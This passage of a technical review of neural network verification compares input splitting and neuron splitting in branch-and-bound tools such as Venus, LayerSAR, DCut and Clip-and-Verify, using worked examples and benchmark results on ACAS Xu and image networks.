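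Solving time also grows much more slowly than the pattern count. In the MNIST experiments by Xiao and colleagues, a network with 101 unstable neurons took about a thirteenth as long as one with 278. If each extra unstable neuron multiplies the time by the same factor, that factor is about 1.015, compared with 2 for the pattern count. An input split would then have to stabilize about 48 neurons in each child to break even, rather than the one it would need if time doubled with each unstable neuron. This estimate is rough because it compares two separately trained networks.

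Input splits also tighten the bounds of neurons that stay unstable, a benefit the pattern count doesn't measure. On the whole square, the largest gaps in the four triangle relaxations add up to about 3.2. Halving x lowers this sum to 1.2 in the left half and 1.8 in the right, even though all four neurons are still unstable on the right. Splitting on neuron a removes only that neuron's gap, which leaves 2.0 in both parts if the verifier doesn't update the other neurons' bounds. Halving x therefore leaves a smaller total gap than the neuron split in both children, although it ranks lower by pattern count.

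Tighter bounds matter because a verifier can discard a subproblem as soon as its bound proves the property, without checking the activation patterns inside. Apparent instability also favors input splits, since one split can remove it from the same neuron in both children. The number of possible patterns on the parent box reflects neither effect, so a practical rule has to measure what a split achieves.

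### How Venus decides when to switch

Venus, a tool by Botoeva and colleagues, decides separately for each box when to stop splitting inputs. It then encodes the box as a MILP and passes it to a solver, which branches on the neurons that are still unstable. Venus never returns to input splits within that box.

The candidate for each split is the input with the highest average stability ratio, which on the unit square is x. Venus then checks whether the split is worth making. It gives each box p at depth d the score

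(stability ratio of p − stability ratio of the original box) / d^(1/m),

where the original box has depth 1 and m is a setting. Venus splits only if the average score of the two children is higher than the score of their parent. Dividing by d^(1/m) penalizes depth, and a larger m makes the penalty smaller. Botoeva and colleagues recommend a high m for networks with few inputs, to encourage splitting, and a low one for networks with many. A separate cut-off stops the splitting of any box whose stability ratio is already high enough, whatever its score.

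With m = 20, the whole square scores 0 and its two halves average 0.24, so Venus halves x. The left half has a stability ratio of 0.5 and a score of 0.48. Halving y there would give ratios of 0.5 and 0.75 and raise the average score to 0.59, so Venus splits again if the cut-off allows it. A cut-off of 0.7 does, but with a cut-off of 0.4 Venus would have stopped at the left half and passed it to the solver with two yes-or-no variables, one each for a and d.

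The depth penalty is mild. With m = 20, the children's average gain in stability ratio has to exceed the parent's by only about 2% at depth 2 and about 0.5% at depth 10. With m = 4, the figures are about 11% and 2.4%. The required improvement shrinks as the search goes deeper, which may be why Botoeva and colleagues still saw excessive splitting in some cases and added the cut-off.

The rule can also stop too early, because it evaluates only the next split. Suppose the network on the unit square had only neurons a and d. Halving x or y alone stabilizes neither neuron, so all the scores are zero and Venus would send the whole square to the solver. Halving both inputs would stabilize d in two of the four quarters and a in one. With hundreds of inputs, a single split often stabilizes nothing, so the rule is more likely to stop early, though stopping is also usually the right decision.

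### Venus on aircraft and image networks

Botoeva and colleagues tested Venus on ACAS Xu with a cut-off of 0.7 and m = 20, so fewer than 90 of the network's 300 ReLUs are unstable on a box that reaches the cut-off. On images they used a cut-off of 0.4 and m = 4. Venus could then switch with as many as 614 ReLUs unstable on their MNIST network, which has two layers of 512 neurons. Their CIFAR-10 network had 2,048 hidden neurons in three layers. Each pixel could change by 0.05 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

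The comparison included NSVerify, which uses a plain MILP encoding, and the tools Neurify and Marabou. The table gives the number of queries solved, with the total time in seconds in brackets:

| Queries | Venus | Neurify | Marabou | NSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (172) | 170 (19,643) | 167 (23,629) | 156 (140,917) | 6 (86,400) |
| MNIST (100) | 100 (5,953) | 65 (126,007) | 0 (86,400) | 95 (26,907) |
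| CIFAR-10 (100) | 100 (857) | 76 (87,178) | 0 (86,400) | 100 (6,899) |

In the ACAS Xu row, the difference between 170 and 6 overstates the effect of splitting inputs before calling a MILP solver. Each query had a limit of one hour and each set of queries had a limit of 24 hours, and NSVerify used up the full 24 hours. If it ran the queries one after another, 24 timeouts would have been enough to end the run, and it may never have started most of the 172.

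Venus differed from NSVerify in other ways besides its input splits. It computed neuron bounds with symbolic intervals, added stronger constraints to the MILP and solved several subproblems in parallel. Its dependency analysis was turned off for ACAS Xu, so that can't explain the gap between the two tools. Neurify, which also splits input ranges on these networks, solved nearly as many queries as Venus. On the queries that all three of the best tools solved, Neurify averaged 17 seconds and Venus averaged 36.

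For MNIST, Botoeva and colleagues did isolate the effect of input splitting, by switching parts of Venus on and off. "Stronger constraints" here means a tighter MILP description of each ReLU:

| Version | Solved | Average time (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic MILP | 98 | 38.2 | 13,555 |
| With input splitting | 98 | 42.6 | 11,410 |
| With stronger constraints | 100 | 36.0 | 6,778 |
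| With both | 100 | 36.8 | 8,278 |

The averages cover only images that every version solved. Adding input splits to the basic MILP made Venus about 12% slower on average, but the total time fell by 16% because a few hard images dominate it. The averages imply that every version solved the same 97 images. If the two unsolved images each ran for the full hour, the one remaining image took about 2,650 seconds without input splitting and 80 seconds with it, though it may not have been the same image both times. When the stronger constraints were already on, input splitting increased both the average and the total.

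Botoeva and colleagues conclude that input splitting is not effective for high-dimensional inputs, and their MNIST averages support this. They also cite the weak image results of Neurify and Marabou, but that evidence is less direct because Wu and colleagues describe Neurify as splitting input ranges on ACAS Xu and working on individual ReLUs in other networks. Neurify ran out of memory on the 35 MNIST queries it failed.

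Another experiment varied how much the MNIST pixels could change, from 0.01 to 0.2. Venus needed the most time between 0.05 and 0.07. Below that range the neuron bounds are tighter, and above it more images have counterexamples, which end the search early. Wider boxes have more unstable neurons, so a switching rule based only on stability can't account for the drop in time above 0.07.

### Other ways to choose the input

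Venus uses the stability ratio both to choose which input to split and to decide when to stop splitting inputs. Other tools choose the input by other methods, which differ in how much they compute before each split and in whether they measure the inputs, the neurons or the output.

Halving the widest input, as the BaB method of Bunel and colleagues does, works best if the inputs have comparable units and similar effects on the network. ReluVal's gradient rule also accounts for the output's slope. Rubies-Royo and colleagues object that its bound on the slope can be very loose, and that the network may reach the steepest slope only in a tiny part of the box, if at all. The bounding error comes from the relaxed ReLUs, so they argue that the rule should choose which input to split based on those.

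Rubies-Royo and colleagues base their own rule on a by-product of linear programming. When a solver finds a neuron's lower or upper limit, it also returns a "shadow price" for each constraint, the rate at which the limit would change if that constraint moved. For a first-layer neuron, the constraints are the faces of the box, so the shadow prices directly show how fast each limit changes as a face moves inward. For a deeper neuron, moving a face also changes the triangles around earlier ReLUs, so the rule adds up these indirect effects layer by layer.

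Multiplying each rate by the distance from the face to the centre gives the estimated limits that go into the rule's total of −l × u. These estimates are only approximate in deeper layers, because the rates hold for small movements and a halving moves the face a long way. The formula also scores only one of the two halves, so it can favour a cut that leaves the other half difficult.

Their ACAS Xu experiment gave each network three hours. Besides the results for properties 3 and 8, it produced these:

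| Property | Subproblems, gradient rule | Subproblems, shadow prices | Time, relative to gradient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 87% |
| 2 | 17,619 | 6,927 | 56% |
| 4 | 84 | 82 | 92% |
| 5 | 491 | 369 | 88% |
| 6 | more than 1,808 | 1,210 | less than 68% |
| 9 | 947 | 737 | 79% |
| 10 | 105 | 63 | 77% |

The gradient rule timed out on property 6 and on four of the 34 networks for property 2. With shadow prices, the verifier finished property 6 and timed out on two networks for property 2. Neither version finished property 7. On the 30 networks for property 2 that both versions completed, shadow prices cut the time by 13%. Much of the larger saving in the table therefore comes from the hardest networks.

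The exception is property 8, which the network violates. The search can stop at the first counterexample, so the result depends heavily on which half the verifier explores first. Proofs are a fairer test of a splitting rule because the verifier has to finish every box. Shadow prices reduced the number of subproblems for every property that both versions proved.

The BaBSB method of Bunel and colleagues tries halving each input, estimates the lower bound on the output in both halves, and chooses the input for which the worse of these two bounds is highest. A split that makes one half easy but leaves the other unchanged therefore scores no better than not splitting. Each estimate requires one backward pass through the network, using limits computed beforehand. The work for each decision grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs, which rules the method out for large images.

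### What stability counts leave out

Two splits with the same average stability ratio can leave very different amounts of work. If four neurons are unstable, a split that leaves two unstable in one child and four in the other raises the average ratio by 0.25, as does a split that leaves three in each. Venus scores the two splits equally, but the first allows 20 activation patterns and the second 16. The uneven split may also leave one child nearly as hard to verify as its parent. Scoring each split by its worse child, as BaBSB does with output bounds, avoids this problem, but doing so with stability ratios would often produce ties. On the unit square, for example, the worse half has a ratio of zero whether the verifier cuts x or y.

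The stability ratio also counts every neuron equally, regardless of how much it affects the output. A single loose neuron with a large outgoing weight can prevent a proof. Fixing ten neurons with tiny outgoing weights raises the ratio more than fixing that one, but may not move the output bound at all, because each adds little error to the output.

Rubies-Royo and colleagues' total measures how unstable each neuron is, but it too ignores outgoing weights, and it depends on how the network's weights are scaled. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. Yet both of the neuron's limits become 10 times as large, so its term −l × u becomes 100 times as large and can dominate the choice. The stability ratio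 doesn't change, and neither does the bound used in BaBSB, because that bound multiplies the gap −lu/(u − l) by a coefficient that reflects the neuron's effect on the output.

Research on neuron splits mainly addresses the problem that some neurons matter more than others. According to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), well-chosen ReLU splits make significantly more progress than poor ones. The paper discusses an existing method, FSB, which uses quick scores to pick a few candidate neurons and simulates a split on each before choosing one. *Learning to Split* (2025) trains a splitting rule by reinforcement learning, but every split in its search tree is still on a ReLU. Lu and Kumar, who train a network to imitate a slow but effective splitting rule, note that a verifier could split either an input or a neuron at each step.

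To decide when to switch, the verifier must compare the best available input split with the best neuron split, using the same measure for both. An estimated change in the output bound is a suitable measure. The stability ratio would favor neuron splits, because each one stabilizes at least one neuron in both children and would automatically beat most input splits.

### Choosing the kind of split in advance

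Many tools avoid the comparison by fixing the kind of split before the search starts. Marabou 2.0 does this with a ten-input limit, as Wu and colleagues describe, and PyRAT chooses by network size. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that maps which inputs lead to a given set of outputs. The tool can split the input region along inputs or along ReLU boundaries, and the user selects one kind for the run. Better rules for choosing which input to split roughly halved the time the tool needed for a given precision, so the choice of split still matters after the kind is fixed.

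These rules of thumb can disagree. Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 competition benchmark, TLLVerifyBench, whose networks have two inputs but up to 67 million parameters. A limit on the number of inputs favours input splits there, while a limit on network size favours neuron splits. Another benchmark, safeNLP, has a network with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters, so the input limit may favour neuron splits and the size limit may favour input splits.

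For the 2020 Marabou experiment, Wu and colleagues report results for always splitting inputs, always splitting ReLUs, and a hybrid that splits inputs on ACAS Xu and ReLUs on the image networks. The hybrid solved 559 of the 680 problems, a figure they calculated from the other two runs. That is only five more than always splitting ReLUs, but 143 more than always splitting inputs, so always splitting ReLUs was a much safer default in that experiment.

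The experiment provides little evidence about where the limit should lie. Its networks had 5, 128, 784 or 2,048 inputs, so any limit from 5 to 127 would have produced the same hybrid. The number of inputs is also only a proxy for how many matter. If a property fixes all but three pixels of an image, the problem effectively has three inputs.

When Marabou divides work by splitting inputs, it switches between input and neuron splits during the search based on time instead of stability. The solver splits neurons within each part, with an initial time limit in seconds equal to a tenth of the number of ReLUs, or about 30 seconds for 300 ReLUs. Marabou returns to input splits, dividing the part into four, only when the limit runs out.

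A time limit measures difficulty directly, so it reflects the effects of tighter bounds and early proofs without any need to predict them. The drawback is wasted work, because the solver starts again on each new piece. Wu and colleagues prove that when the property holds, fewer than one call in four runs out of time with these settings. This limits the number of failed calls but not their share of the total time, since a few failed calls can take longer than many quick successes.

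### Both kinds of split in one search tree

Some recent tools choose between inputs and neurons at every step. CORA, the verifier that uses the scoring rule of Koller, Ladner and Althoff, does what Ladner and colleagues call "simultaneous input and neuron splitting". The scores determine the mixture, so there is no separate switching point. In its ACAS Xu comparison with a slope-based rule, both versions could split inputs and neurons, so the results measure the quality of the scores, not the benefit of mixing.

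*Closing the Loop* applies the same idea to a network that controls a moving system. At each time step, the network maps the system's state to an action, which changes the state for the next step. The tool, CLIPPER, has to prove that the system reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states. It can split a neuron at any time step or halve the range of one state coordinate. Splitting the starting state is an ordinary input split. Splitting a later state is something between an input split and a neuron split, since it narrows the network's input at that step without directly narrowing the original box.

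CLIPPER compares these options by using one backward calculation to find how sensitive the final bound is to each neuron and each state coordinate. It uses the size of each sensitivity to estimate how much a split there would improve the bound, then makes the split with the largest estimate. This puts all the candidates in the same units, but the estimate is crude because it is a local rate of change, whereas a split alters a whole interval. The paper leaves better scores to future work.

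CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 benchmark problems, two more than the next best tool. In a separate test on two problems, it made splits until it had 96 subproblems, once with state splits limited to the starting state and once with splits of later states also allowed. Allowing later states made the computed set of final states 1.4 times smaller on one problem and 1.7 times smaller on the other, but took 15% to 25% longer. The test shows that splitting partway through the computation can be worthwhile, but it doesn't compare input splits with neuron splits, or an early switch between them with a late one.

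Bright, a verifier that Peeperkorn and Botoeva entered in the 2026 competition, is closer in design to Venus. It runs branch-and-bound on a graphics processor and can pass subproblems to a MILP solver "under certain conditions", which the competition report doesn't specify. PyRAT, which fixes the kind of split according to problem size, came third, CORA sixth and Bright seventh. These rankings also depend on other factors, such as bounding methods and the number of supported benchmarks, so they don't show which way of combining splits is best.

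A direct test would run one verifier on the same problems, vary only when it switches from splitting inputs to splitting neurons, and record the total time. Venus has a cut-off that controls this switch, but Botoeva and colleagues report results for only one cut-off per benchmark. They tested turning off input splitting on MNIST, where they expected it to help least, but not on ACAS Xu, where the choice of switching point would matter most.

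## How neuron splits shrink the input box in return

When a verifier splits on a neuron, it also divides the input box into inputs that make the neuron active and inputs that make it inactive. If the inputs for one phase all lie in one part of the box, the verifier can trim the box to that part and recompute its bounds there, which may stabilize more neurons, as an input split can.

### From a phase to a smaller box

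Suppose that a verifier assumes that a first-layer neuron z = w·x + b is inactive, so w·x + b ≤ 0. On the current box, z runs from l to u, and it equals l at the corner where every input is at whichever end of its range lowers z. From that corner, z can rise by at most |l| before the neuron becomes active. Moving input i a distance t away from its end raises z by |wᵢ|t. The other inputs can't compensate for this, because they already lower z as much as they can. So t is at most |l|/|wᵢ|, and the same argument from the opposite corner covers the active phase. Input i keeps at most this much of its range:

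|l|/|wᵢ| if the neuron is inactive,  u/|wᵢ| if it is active.

Zhou and colleagues prove an equivalent formula and show that, for a single constraint, no smaller box contains all the inputs that satisfy it. The update takes one pass over the input dimensions and needs no solver. If the assumed phase is impossible on the box, the part contains no inputs and the verifier can discard it.

The four neurons on the unit square show how much this achieves:

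| Assumed phase | Remaining box | Other neurons fixed there |
|---|---|---|
| a = 3x − 2y inactive | x from 0 to 0.67 | none |
| b = 4x + y − 3.1 inactive | x from 0 to 0.775 | none |
| b active | x from 0.525 to 1 | none |
| c = x + 2y − 2.6 active | x from 0.6 to 1, y from 0.8 to 1 | b (active) |
| a active, c inactive, or d = y − x in either phase | whole square | none |

Assuming that c is active leaves only 8% of the square, and b is at least 0.1 everywhere in that 8%. The other splits do less. Assuming that a is inactive forces d to be active, but the trimmed box doesn't show this, because the box also contains points such as x = 0.6, y = 0, where a is active. Splitting on d trims nothing, because its boundary is the diagonal and the triangle on either side spans the full range of both inputs.

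The formula also shows that a neuron split cuts the range of input i at least in half in one child exactly when |wᵢ|rᵢ is at least the smaller of |l| and u. Halving input i fixes the neuron in one child under the same condition. Both happen when the neuron's boundary lies entirely in one of the two halves of the box created by splitting input i.

The number of inputs therefore limits both kinds of split. If a neuron depends equally on n inputs, splitting the neuron trims the box only when zero lies in the outer 1/n of the neuron's interval, at either end. That fraction is one fifth with five inputs and about 0.13% with 784.

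Several phases together can trim the box more. If c is active and a is inactive, the two updates leave x between 0.6 and 0.67 and y between 0.8 and 1. Both b and d are active throughout that box, so two splits have fixed all four neurons. The box could still be smaller. Applying the updates one after the other raises the lower limit of y to 0.9 or 0.967, depending on which comes first, and a linear program that uses both constraints together raises it to 0.975. Zhou and colleagues usually apply the updates separately so that a graphics processor can run them in parallel.

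### Why the constraint is only approximate for deeper neurons

If every ReLU that feeds a neuron is stable on the box, the neuron's pre-activation is exactly a linear function of the inputs there. A hyperplane then separates the inputs for its two phases, as in the first layer.

If unstable ReLUs come before a neuron, the verifier has only linear bounds on z, L(x) ≤ z ≤ U(x). An active neuron must have U(x) ≥ 0, so the verifier can safely discard inputs with U(x) < 0 from the active phase. It can likewise discard inputs with L(x) > 0 from the inactive phase. But an input that satisfies U(x) ≥ 0 may still make the neuron inactive, and the trimmed boxes for the two phases may overlap.

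Yin and colleagues give an example with one input x between −1 and 1. The first neuron computes x and the second computes 4·ReLU(x) − 1, which is positive when x is above 0.25. The triangle relaxation gives the second neuron an upper function of 2x + 1. If the verifier uses this function to divide the inputs, it cuts at x = −0.5, and the second neuron is still unstable on the right-hand part. Then splitting on the first neuron at x = 0 makes the second neuron's function exact, but the second neuron still changes sign at 0.25. If the verifier splits on the first neuron at the start, the second split can cut exactly at 0.25, which leaves the second neuron stable on both sides.

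A verifier can also record the second neuron as active and use its exact line, even though the box contains inputs that make the neuron inactive. The proof remains valid because the other branch covers those inputs. The split therefore doesn't depend on trimming the box, though trimming helps.

### LayerSAR's splits in the earliest unstable layer

LayerSAR, the tool by Yin and colleagues, splits neurons only in the earliest unstable layer, so each split gives an exact constraint. It adds each new constraint to those from earlier splits, then finds the lowest and highest values each input can take under all of them. This takes two linear programs per input, or ten for an ACAS Xu network.

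Exact constraints limit how deep the search can go. Each split leaves at least one fewer unstable neuron in each part, and stable neurons stay stable because LayerSAR records their phases. If U neurons are unstable after the first round of bound propagation, none remain after at most U levels, and LayerSAR can then decide the property exactly. However, a tree of depth U can still have 2^U parts.

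LayerSAR also shrinks the box with a constraint from the output. If the upper linear function of an output doesn't prove the property, a counterexample can exist only where that function exceeds the limit. In the example with neuron a, this leaves only inputs with 3x < 2y − 1. The active phase of a requires 3x > 2y, so LayerSAR can discard that phase immediately. In the inactive phase, x is at most about 0.33 and y is at least 0.5, and one more round of bound propagation completes the proof.

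Yin and colleagues ran LayerSAR on four properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They compared it with nnenum, which splits ReLUs in parallel, and with Venus2, the successor to Venus. All three tools solved all 180 problems:

| Property | Networks that satisfy it | LayerSAR (s) | nnenum (s) | Venus2 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 108 | 216 | 111 |
| 2 | 6 | 63 | 109 | 389 |
| 3 | 42 | 11 | 40 | 15 |
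| 4 | 42 | 6 | 35 | 12 |
| All | 135 of 180 | 188 | 400 | 527 |

Nearly all of LayerSAR's speed advantage over Venus2 comes from property 2, which 39 of the 45 networks violate. LayerSAR tests corners and midpoints of each trimmed box as possible counterexamples, which is especially useful when a network violates the property. On property 1, which every network satisfies, the two tools took almost the same time. Yin and colleagues report that LayerSAR was 114 times as fast as Neurify, but they counted each of Neurify's five timeouts as an hour, and these make up 84% of Neurify's total time.

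In another test, LayerSAR trimmed the range of only the first input after each split. The number of iterations rose from about 1.16 million to 1.48 billion, and the time from 188 seconds to about five days. With no trimming, it failed on most of the properties. Trimming matters this much partly because LayerSAR computes its neuron bounds from the box alone, so a constraint that doesn't change the box can help with the final check but doesn't tighten the bounds of other neurons.

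Yin and colleagues also tried choosing neurons from any layer, with each neuron split at most once:

| How LayerSAR chose the neuron | Problems left unsolved | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Widest interval in the earliest unstable layer | 0 | 188 |
| Most dependent neurons | 20 | 4,978 |
| Gradient score | 21 | 7,066 |
| Random | 17 | 73,241 |

The unsolved problems all concern property 2. They remained unsolved because splitting a deeper neuron doesn't always fix its phase when the verifier divides the inputs with approximate constraints. The test therefore supports splitting early layers first in a tool like LayerSAR, but not necessarily in one that records the phase of every neuron it splits.

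Solving linear programs after every split can be slow. An MNIST image, for example, would need 1,568 of them each time. LayerSAR can therefore wait for several splits before trimming. Trimming after every split was fastest on properties 1 and 2, and after every second split on properties 3 and 4. In a small MNIST experiment with moderate pixel changes, LayerSAR proved fewer properties than nnenum and Venus2. Yin and colleagues attribute this to LayerSAR's looser bounds. With larger changes, it found more counterexamples than either.

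### Why DCut needs fewer subproblems but more time

Splitting on d trims nothing because an ordinary box can't follow a diagonal boundary. DCut avoids this problem by rotating the coordinates. For deeper neurons, the constraints are approximate, so Hjort and Rezine allow a split to produce up to three parts. The neuron is certainly active where L(x) ≥ 0, certainly inactive where U(x) ≤ 0, and undecided where L(x) ≤ 0 ≤ U(x). In the one-input example from Yin and colleagues, DCut's relaxation gives L(x) = 2x − 1 and U(x) = 2x + 1. The second neuron is then inactive for x up to −0.5, active from 0.5 upwards, and undecided in between. Because of the undecided parts, Hjort and Rezine can't guarantee that the search ends.

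On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.5% of the instances but was faster in only 11.6%, because each subproblem requires linear programs and two rounds of bound propagation. This extra work saves time only if it removes enough subproblems. On one instance of property 1, DCut finished with 17,532 verified subproblems while ReluVal needed 621,592, so DCut could take up to about 35 times as long on each and still finish sooner. But DCut solved about 91% of the instances in under ten seconds, with an average of 0.7 seconds, so most instances left little time to save.

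Fewer subproblems also didn't always mean a shallower search. The average depth of DCut's verified subproblems was lower than ReluVal's in only 46% of the instances. Hjort and Rezine suggest that DCut may finish the easy parts early and leave only hard ones, or that its rule for choosing neurons may be poor.

### Tightening the neurons directly

A verifier can also apply a constraint directly to another neuron's bounds, without first replacing the allowed inputs with a box. Zhou and colleagues call this complete clipping and the box update relaxed clipping.

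Their example has an input x₁ between −1 and 2 and an input x₂ between −2 and 1, with two neurons:

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6,  z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

The ReLU inputs z₁ and z₂ have intervals of −2 to 22 and −13 to 5, so both neurons are unstable. The output is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), and we need to prove it is never negative. Over the whole input box, linear bounds give the output a lower limit of about −3.17.

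If the verifier now assumes that z₁ is inactive, then since l = −2, the range of x₁ can be at most 2/1 = 2 wide and the range of x₂ at most 2/7. The box shrinks to −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 5/7 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, about 6% of its original area. The upper limit of z₂ falls from 5 to about −2.71, so the second neuron is inactive too.

Complete clipping instead computes the highest value of z₂ among the inputs where z₁ ≤ 0:

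1. Without the constraint, z₂ is highest at x₁ = 2, x₂ = −2, where it equals 5. But z₁ equals 22 there, so it has to fall by 22.
2. Raising x₂ lowers z₁ by 7 per unit and z₂ by 1. Lowering x₁ lowers z₁ by only 1 per unit and z₂ by 5. The cheaper option is to raise x₂.
3. Raising x₂ all the way to 1 brings z₁ down to 1 and z₂ down to 2.
4. Lowering x₁ by 1 brings z₁ to 0 and z₂ to −3.

The upper limit is therefore −3, slightly lower than the −2.71 from the trimmed box. The difference matters more for z₁. The trimmed box still contains inputs where z₁ reaches 2, so if the verifier relies on the box alone, its lower limit for the output improves only to −2. Complete clipping gives z₁ ≤ 0, which makes the output exactly 0 and proves this branch. (The property is false in the other branch, since the output is −1 at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1.)

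In this procedure, each unit of progress towards meeting the constraint lowers the value the verifier is maximizing by as little as possible. Zhou and colleagues prove that this gives the exact limit of a linear function under one constraint, and that most of the computation goes into sorting the inputs by the ratio of value lost to progress made. On the unit square, the procedure also shows that d is active when a is inactive, which the trimmed box did not show.

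Their method handles multiple constraints one at a time, so the limits are valid but may not be the tightest possible. It took 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor. A commercial linear programming solver, stopped after ten steps, was about as accurate but took 2.47 seconds. But complete clipping has to run separately for each limit of each neuron, while the verifier trims the box once for the whole network.

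### Clipping during input splits

Clip-and-Verify can also trim boxes when a verifier splits only inputs, using constraints from the output instead of from neuron phases. Bound propagation gives a linear lower bound on the output. The property already holds wherever this bound is positive, so the verifier only has to continue on the rest of the box. For example, the triangle relaxation of the network for the larger of x and y bounds its output above by (x + y + 1)/2. To prove that the output never exceeds 1.2, the verifier only has to check where both inputs are at least 0.4.

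Zhou and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, on lsnc, a benchmark of stability properties for neural controllers, and on nn4sys, which contains networks used in computer systems. "Box only" uses relaxed clipping after each input split, so that each child's box is trimmed separately. "Full" adds complete clipping:

| Benchmark | Subproblems: none | Box only | Full | Time (s): none | Box only | Full |
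|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 115 | 98 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 281 | 150 | 169 |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 | 1,166 | 2,846 |

Full clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96.3% on lsnc, 78.6% on ACAS Xu and 51.8% on nn4sys. However, it reduced the running time on lsnc by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys it was 80% slower than no clipping. Complete clipping removed only 7% of the subproblems left after the box updates on nn4sys, compared with 92% on lsnc, so it took far more time than it saved. Trimming the box alone was faster than no clipping on all three benchmarks.

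Complete clipping helped more on the hardest control problems. It solved the quadrotor problem in about 22 hours, while the box updates alone took about 58. On a version with a larger set of starting states, only complete clipping finished, after about 29 hours.

### Clipping during neuron splits

When the verifier splits neurons, the constraints come from the neurons' phases. Clip-and-Verify stores the linear functions of every unstable neuron at the start. When the search later fixes a neuron's phase, the stored function provides the constraint without new bound propagation. The tool can then trim the input box, re-evaluate the stored functions on it, and apply complete clipping to the neurons that seem to loosen the output bound most.

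Zhou and colleagues added clipping to two neuron-splitting methods and tested them on image networks. One was β-CROWN, which normally computes the limits of the hidden neurons only once. The other, BICCOS, also learns extra constraints during the search. The table shows how many properties each version proved:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With clipping | BICCOS | With clipping | Most that could hold |
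|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Clipping increased the number of proved properties in every case, but by at most 10%. These gains are hard to compare with those for input splits, because Zhou and colleagues measured the latter mainly by counting subproblems, on benchmarks where the number of proofs hardly changed. They relied on complete clipping for these image networks. Trimming the box probably contributed little, because a typical constraint on an image spreads its weight over many pixels.

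### How one neuron's phase fixes another's

Botoeva and colleagues look for dependencies, in which one neuron's phase determines another's. They take two neurons in the same layer and compute each neuron's range along the other's boundary. Along the boundary of b, neuron c lies between −1.825 and −0.075, so it is always inactive there. Along the boundary of c, neuron b lies between 0.3 and 1.7, so it is always active there. The boundaries therefore don't cross inside the square, and c must be inactive whenever b is.

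Venus uses a simpler check for neurons in consecutive layers. It subtracts the earlier neuron's largest possible contribution from the later neuron's upper limit. For b and the second-layer neuron q = ReLU(b) + ReLU(c) − 1, this gives 1.3 − 1.9 = −0.6, so q must be inactive whenever b is.

Botoeva and colleagues measured the effect on their MNIST network by adding dependencies to the basic MILP encoding. The average time on images that every version solved fell from 38.2 to 25.8 seconds, but both versions solved 98 of the 100 images. The average was 30.1 seconds with only the dependencies between layers and 33.0 with only those within a layer. Finding dependencies also takes time, and Venus was fastest when it looked for them only about once in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities during the MILP search. Botoeva and colleagues turned the analysis off for ACAS Xu, so the experiment doesn't show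 whether dependencies help after many input splits.

VeriStable, by Duong and colleagues, builds a MILP that includes all the phases assumed so far on a branch, rather than looking for specific pairs of neurons. It then uses a solver to tighten the bounds of up to 64 undecided neurons, starting with the bound closer to zero for each neuron. If that bound reaches zero, the neuron is stable and VeriStable can skip the other bound.

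This tightening is slower than a closed-form update, but it can combine constraints from many earlier splits without reducing them to a box. On the 51 hard MNIST problems, it raised the number solved from 4 to 6 when the search explored one branch at a time, from 14 to 38 when the search ran in parallel, and from 17 to 48 when the parallel search could also restart with what it had learned. Duong and colleagues attribute the larger gains to the two techniques working together, since stabilizing neurons leaves fewer branches and a parallel search can then cover a larger share of them at once.
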